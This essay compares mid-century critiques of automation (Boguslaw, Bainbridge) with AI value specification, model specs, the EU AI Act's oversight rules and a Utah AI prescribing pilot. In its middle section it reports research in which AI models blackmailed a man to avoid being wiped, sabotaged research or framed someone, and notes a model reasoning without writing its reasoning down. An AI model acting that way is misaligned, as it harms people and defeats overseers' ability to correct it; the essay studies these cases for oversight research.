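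According to research Bainbridge cites, even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Managers sometimes make operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic controller may also hide a developing fault by compensating for it for as long as it can. An emergent situation can therefore look like an established one on the screen for a long time.

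Bainbridge found a contradiction in the job of supervising such a machine. The designer installs the computer because it decides better than the operator, then asks the operator to check its decisions. The computer applies its rules too fast, and to too many factors, for anyone to follow in real time. The operator can only judge whether a decision looks acceptable, and if it does not, has no good way of knowing whether the computer or their own judgment is wrong. At one plant she knew, managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. Under the operating unit approach, switching to manual was disobedience, but it may also have kept those operators in practice.

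Only some of the experiments she reviews favour human control. Ephrath and Young found that people controlled a single process better by hand, but that an autopilot improved performance in a cockpit simulator, where the task was more complex. In another study by Ephrath, computer assistance made results worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. Johannsen and Rouse found that pilots using an autopilot reported planning less deeply when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, but more deeply when the aircraft itself had an emergency. The autopilot had presumably dealt with the outside conditions for them, while in the emergency it freed them to think about other things.

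These results make it hard to say whether people or machines generally handle novelty better. They also count against the common practice of comparing the two by how operators perform after years of watching a screen, because an operator's failure then reflects what the job does to people. A designer who takes the failure as proof that operators are unreliable will probably automate more and make the next failure worse. Bainbridge's account closely fits Boguslaw's worry, although the damage she describes comes more from disuse and boredom than from rigid rules.

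### Principles in place of rules

Heuristic design is a different reply to Boguslaw's argument. The designer does not have to foresee the storm if the system has a suitable principle, such as "When many aircraft leave their routes together, look for a common cause before treating any of them as hostile." The same principle would cover other unforeseen causes, such as a closed airport or a failed radio beacon.

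The principle helps, but somebody still has to apply it, and an air raid is a common cause too. A program of the 1960s could look for causes only in the data it received, and its programmers would have had to specify what counted as a cause, which largely turns the principle back into a list. An operator with the same principle could find another telephone line and ring the weather bureau. Heuristic design therefore weakens Boguslaw's objection to rules more than his objection to removing people. It also doesn't settle which mistake is worse when no cause is found, and setting an alarm threshold requires the same judgement.

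Bainbridge recommended something close to heuristic design for training people. Written procedures cannot cover every possibility, so plants rely on operators to fill the gaps. She thought it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then expect them to supply the intelligence. A simulator cannot present a fault that nobody knows about, but operators can practise general strategies on faults unfamiliar to them. She also suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that idea seemed laughable.

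Cooley wanted to design equipment around the worker's judgement. One system he describes repeats a machinist's movements, as the machine tools Noble studied do, but the machinist makes the cut on a display with a crank or joystick. The machinist needs no programming language and keeps using the skill that an unexpected fault might require. Cooley also describes software by the control engineer Howard Rosenbrock that shows a designer how stable a proposed control system will be and suggests improvements, but leaves the choice to the designer. Cooley found that large companies showed little enthusiasm for the machinists' system, which he attributed to politics. He gives no figures comparing its output with that of ordinary machine tools, so the companies may have had other reasons.

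Cost is one reason. Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, might need the greatest investment in training operators. A customer who bought the system to save money on operators is unlikely to pay for that training, especially after several years without an accident.

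## Value specification and human oversight in AI

The programs Boguslaw wrote about contained only instructions people had written. Today's AI models work differently, and the companies that build them publish long documents describing the values they want the models to act on. AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. No published work seems to connect Boguslaw with this effort, and there is no sign that he influenced it. The comparison is an analogy between two disputes sixty years apart.

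Engineers have since drawn a distinction close to Boguslaw's between established and emergent situations. *Trust & Safety* (Devitt, Horne and colleagues, 2021), a chapter for an Australian robotics roadmap, uses "automation" for carrying out a predefined task where there is little uncertainty, and "autonomous" for a system that operates more or less independently where there is a lot of uncertainty.

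### From written rules to trained behavior

If a programmer in 1965 set an alarm threshold at 5%, the program used 5%, even if that was a bad choice. A company that builds a language model, a program that produces text and can operate other software, cannot set most of the model's behavior this directly. It first trains the model to predict a vast amount of human writing, then adjusts it with example conversations and rewards for preferred answers until the behavior is close enough to what the company wants. The company therefore has to do more than value specification, which means deciding and stating what an AI system should aim at, respect and refuse. It also has to train the model to act on those values, and it may fail.

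Anthropic warns in *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values it intends for its model Claude, that Claude's behavior might not always reflect the document's ideals. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, revised its own document, the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI conceded its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec.

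The new Spec rests on five values. A model should be faithful to what people intend, do as little harm as possible, be honest and open, respect people's ability to make their own choices, and care about them (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). A "chain of command" determines which instructions prevail when they conflict. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers who build products on the model direct it within those boundaries, and users direct it within what developers allow.

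In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says it starts from values because models need to understand people's intentions to use good judgment "in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". This is heuristic design, and OpenAI's reason for it is much the same as Boguslaw's objection to writing every instruction in advance.

A model that uses judgment can also overrule people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes OpenAI's argument that a model that follows instructions only literally is of little use in cases nobody anticipated, but one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces that person's judgment with its own. In OpenAI's example of an angry email, the model may point out that the user could regret sending it, but should not treat its prediction of regret as a decision the user has already made.

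Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so neither the model nor the reader learns from them what to do in difficult cases. If he is right, this is a serious fault, because the five values often conflict, and few people would object to any of them until someone has to rank them. He also thinks OpenAI was wrong to play down instructions such as "love humanity" and describe the change as deleting style guidance.

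### Teaching Claude why

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested how well different kinds of training get values into the company's own models. Anthropic had earlier found that models from across the industry sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In one test, some models with access to a company's email blackmailed a man named Kyle after learning that he was having an affair and was about to wipe them.

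The researchers concluded that a gap in training was largely responsible. Almost all of the safety training for the Claude 4 models had consisted of ordinary chat, but in the test the model acted on its own and used software tools. With little safety training for this kind of work, it reverted to what it had learned from human writing, which includes a lot of science fiction about badly behaved machines.

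The main experiments tested Claude Sonnet 4 in three scenarios that gave it a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. It did so 22% of the time on average. Training it on about 10,000 transcripts of similar dilemmas in which the assistant did nothing wrong reduced the rate only to 15%. With transcripts in which the assistant also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%, and nearly three times as much of this material reduced it to about 1%.

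The best training set, in which the user faces the ethical dilemma and the assistant only gives advice, looked quite unlike the tests. With 3 million tokens (words or parts of words), it did as well as 85 million tokens of material that resembled the tests. In a separate experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

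These results favor teaching principles over drilling examples, at least for this kind of failure. They also show how much can depend on a step that looks purely technical. To make the advice set, the researchers had Claude rewrite each draft answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution. When they skipped that step, the misbehavior rate was 19% instead of about 1%. Anyone can read the constitution, but a member of the public who wanted a say in Claude's values would be unlikely to ask how drafts were rewritten. If Boguslaw is right about values and power, important choices will end up in technical steps like this one, although Anthropic did publish the details.

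A good score on one test may also be a poor guide to behavior in other situations. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests improved the scores but did not reduce misbehavior in a separate, broader audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained partly in this way, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from its training. Kutasov and colleagues say that even a score of zero would not guarantee safety in every situation.

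Opinion within Anthropic is mixed. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which began as an internal document, evhub (2025) judged most current models "pretty well aligned" but was very worried about future ones. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This fits the experiments, in which some methods carried over to new situations and others did not. A company can therefore choose good values, publish them, train for them, and still not know how its model will behave in an unfamiliar situation.

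### Who may choose the values?

The case for letting developers choose a model's values is mostly practical. They train the model, can test it before release, and can set limits that no customer can remove. Someone also has to choose how the model behaves when it has no instructions, and leaving that to chance would not make its behavior neutral. But developers are unelected and have a product to sell. Anthropic notes that people outside the company and several Claude models contributed to its constitution, but the document is still a statement of the company's own intentions.

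Users know their own circumstances best and usually bear the consequences of bad advice. The Model Spec lets them change many defaults, but only within the limits that OpenAI and the developer set, which puts them in much the same position as SAGE's operators. Users may want things that harm other people, so they cannot make the final decision on everything.

Public bodies can represent people who never use a model but are affected by it, and their rules can bind every company at once. Devitt and colleagues want AI systems to be democratically legitimate, which they say requires a way to represent human values in those systems. They also admit that regulation will never keep pace with technology. A government may also want to use AI in ways many of its citizens would oppose.

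OpenAI has said it wants wider participation. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), it rejected AI "whose benefits or control are concentrated in the hands of a few", and in October it asked the public where they disagreed with the new Spec. That is better than not asking, but OpenAI still decides which objections to accept. Some of the bank clerks Enid Mumford studied had more power, because they took charge of organising their own work.

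Developers have a fairly good claim to choose defaults, such as how bluntly a model criticises an essay. Their claim is much weaker when the choice affects people who are neither customers nor users, and in those cases public bodies should set the limits. It is less clear what should happen when the public body is the customer.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026, Anthropic sought assurances that the US military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier that could endanger military systems.

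In August, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, October 2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

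The courts had to decide whether the designations were lawful, a narrower question than who should set the limits. On the wider question, the government could argue that it answers to voters and Anthropic does not, and that no army wants a supplier who might change how its equipment behaves during a war. Anthropic could reply that a company may decline to sell its product for certain purposes, and that it knows better than its customers where the product is unreliable. Both arguments have some force, but the government's is weaker for surveillance of Americans, because the people being watched are the voters it claims to answer to, and they may never find out.

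The dispute also bears on the objection that Boguslaw attributed to designers power that belonged to their customers. Here the customer was strong enough to punish the designer. But the government argued in court that whoever shapes a model has power over those who depend on it, which is nearly what Boguslaw said.

### Oversight in law and in practice

Human oversight means arrangements that let a person understand, check, correct or stop an automated system. The European Union's AI Act (2024) requires it for "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess whether someone qualifies for welfare. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Overseers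 are also expected to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine.

As passed, the Act applied these duties to most high-risk systems from August 2026 and to those that are part of products already under EU safety law from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

Article 14 places the first duty on the designer, which Boguslaw would presumably have welcomed. But being able to reject a machine's answer helps only if the person notices that it is wrong. Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested this with doctors in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Forty-four doctors in Pakistan each diagnosed six written cases. All had taken a twenty-hour course on using AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Half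 could consult ordinary answers from ChatGPT, and the other half could consult answers in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases. The first group scored about 85% and the second about 73%.

The experiment was small, and doctors may be more careful with a real patient than with a written case. Both groups had AI help, so it doesn't show whether doctors do better with AI than without it. But these doctors were in roughly the position that Article 14 is meant to create for overseers. They were free to ignore the AI and had training in when to do so, and the errors still lowered their scores.

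In future, overseers may also have less information about how a model reaches its answers. One way to check a model is to read the reasoning it writes before answering, but Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, a recent model, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. The plant operators Lisanne Bainbridge described could not follow the computer's decisions because it was too fast for them. A doctor or an official could soon be unable to follow a model's decisions because the model has not written down its reasoning.

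Devitt and colleagues explain that Australian workplace law requires employers to reduce risk through engineering before they rely on how people behave. By that standard, a human overseer should only be added to a design that is already safe.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

A pilot programme in Utah combines a restricted design with human review. Since October 5, 2026, an AI from the company Nolla Health has been able to issue new acne prescriptions there without a doctor's visit. Under the conditions described in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026), the AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

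The fixed list is a sensible use of prior specification. Acne is common and doctors know it well, so most patients present an established situation, and the list limits how much harm a bad choice can do. The list does not help a patient whose spots are not acne, since every treatment on it may be wrong for them. The AI needs to recognise such cases and send those patients to a doctor.

In the first stage of review, the physician can stop a mistake before it reaches the patient. In the second, the physician can only find the mistake afterwards and try to correct it. The third stage, a weekly sample, will miss most individual mistakes but can show whether they are becoming more common.

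How much the early stages reveal depends on how often the AI makes serious mistakes and how many of them the physician catches. Suppose the AI makes a serious mistake with 1% of patients, independently of one another, and the physician recognises every one. The chance of finding at least one mistake is 63% among the first 100 patients and 99% among the first 500. If the rate is one in a thousand, the chances are 10% and 39%. The chances also fall if the physician, like the doctors in Pakistan, misses some mistakes. With a 1% error rate and a physician who misses half the mistakes, the chance of finding one among the first 100 patients is 39% instead of 63%.

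The plan therefore seems well suited to finding common faults but not rare ones. That may be reasonable for acne creams, but the same numbers would be much too small for a drug that could kill one patient in a thousand. Deciding when a physician should stop checking every case takes the same kind of judgment as setting an alarm threshold. Medical knowledge is not enough, because the answer also depends on how bad a wrong prescription is compared with a long wait for an appointment.

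The review could also go out of date. Devitt and colleagues point out that frequent software updates undermine checks made before a product is sold. If Nolla replaced its model after the 500th patient, the physician could learn little about the new model from the earlier reviews and would need to start counting again.

### Where the comparison fails

Current AI models considerably weaken Boguslaw's argument against writing every instruction in advance. A model given the twelve unknown tracks from the thunderstorm example could probably suggest a storm as the cause, and look up the weather if it had internet access, although no programmer had written a rule about storms. The advice experiment at Anthropic supports the same point, since a model trained only on advising other people behaved better when it faced a dilemma itself.

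Boguslaw also accused designers of settling questions of value without realising it. This criticism hardly applies to companies that publish statements of their models' values and invite objections, though it may still apply to some choices their engineers make while preparing training data.

Boguslaw's question about whose judgment a system uses is harder to dismiss. A fixed program applies its designer's judgment. In the storm, a trained model would weigh the danger to an airliner against the danger from a bomber based on a mass of human writing, the company's examples and rewards, and its instructions that night. Perhaps nobody chose that weighting. A critic could find a threshold of 5% in an old program and argue that it should be 1%. With a trained model, the critic would have to estimate the threshold by testing the model on many invented raids, and the model might still behave differently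 in a real one.

The operator might also disagree with the model. Under OpenAI's Spec, the model should then state its view and leave the decision to the operator. That protects the operator's authority, but an operator who has seen the model be right for several years may lack both the practice and the confidence to overrule it.
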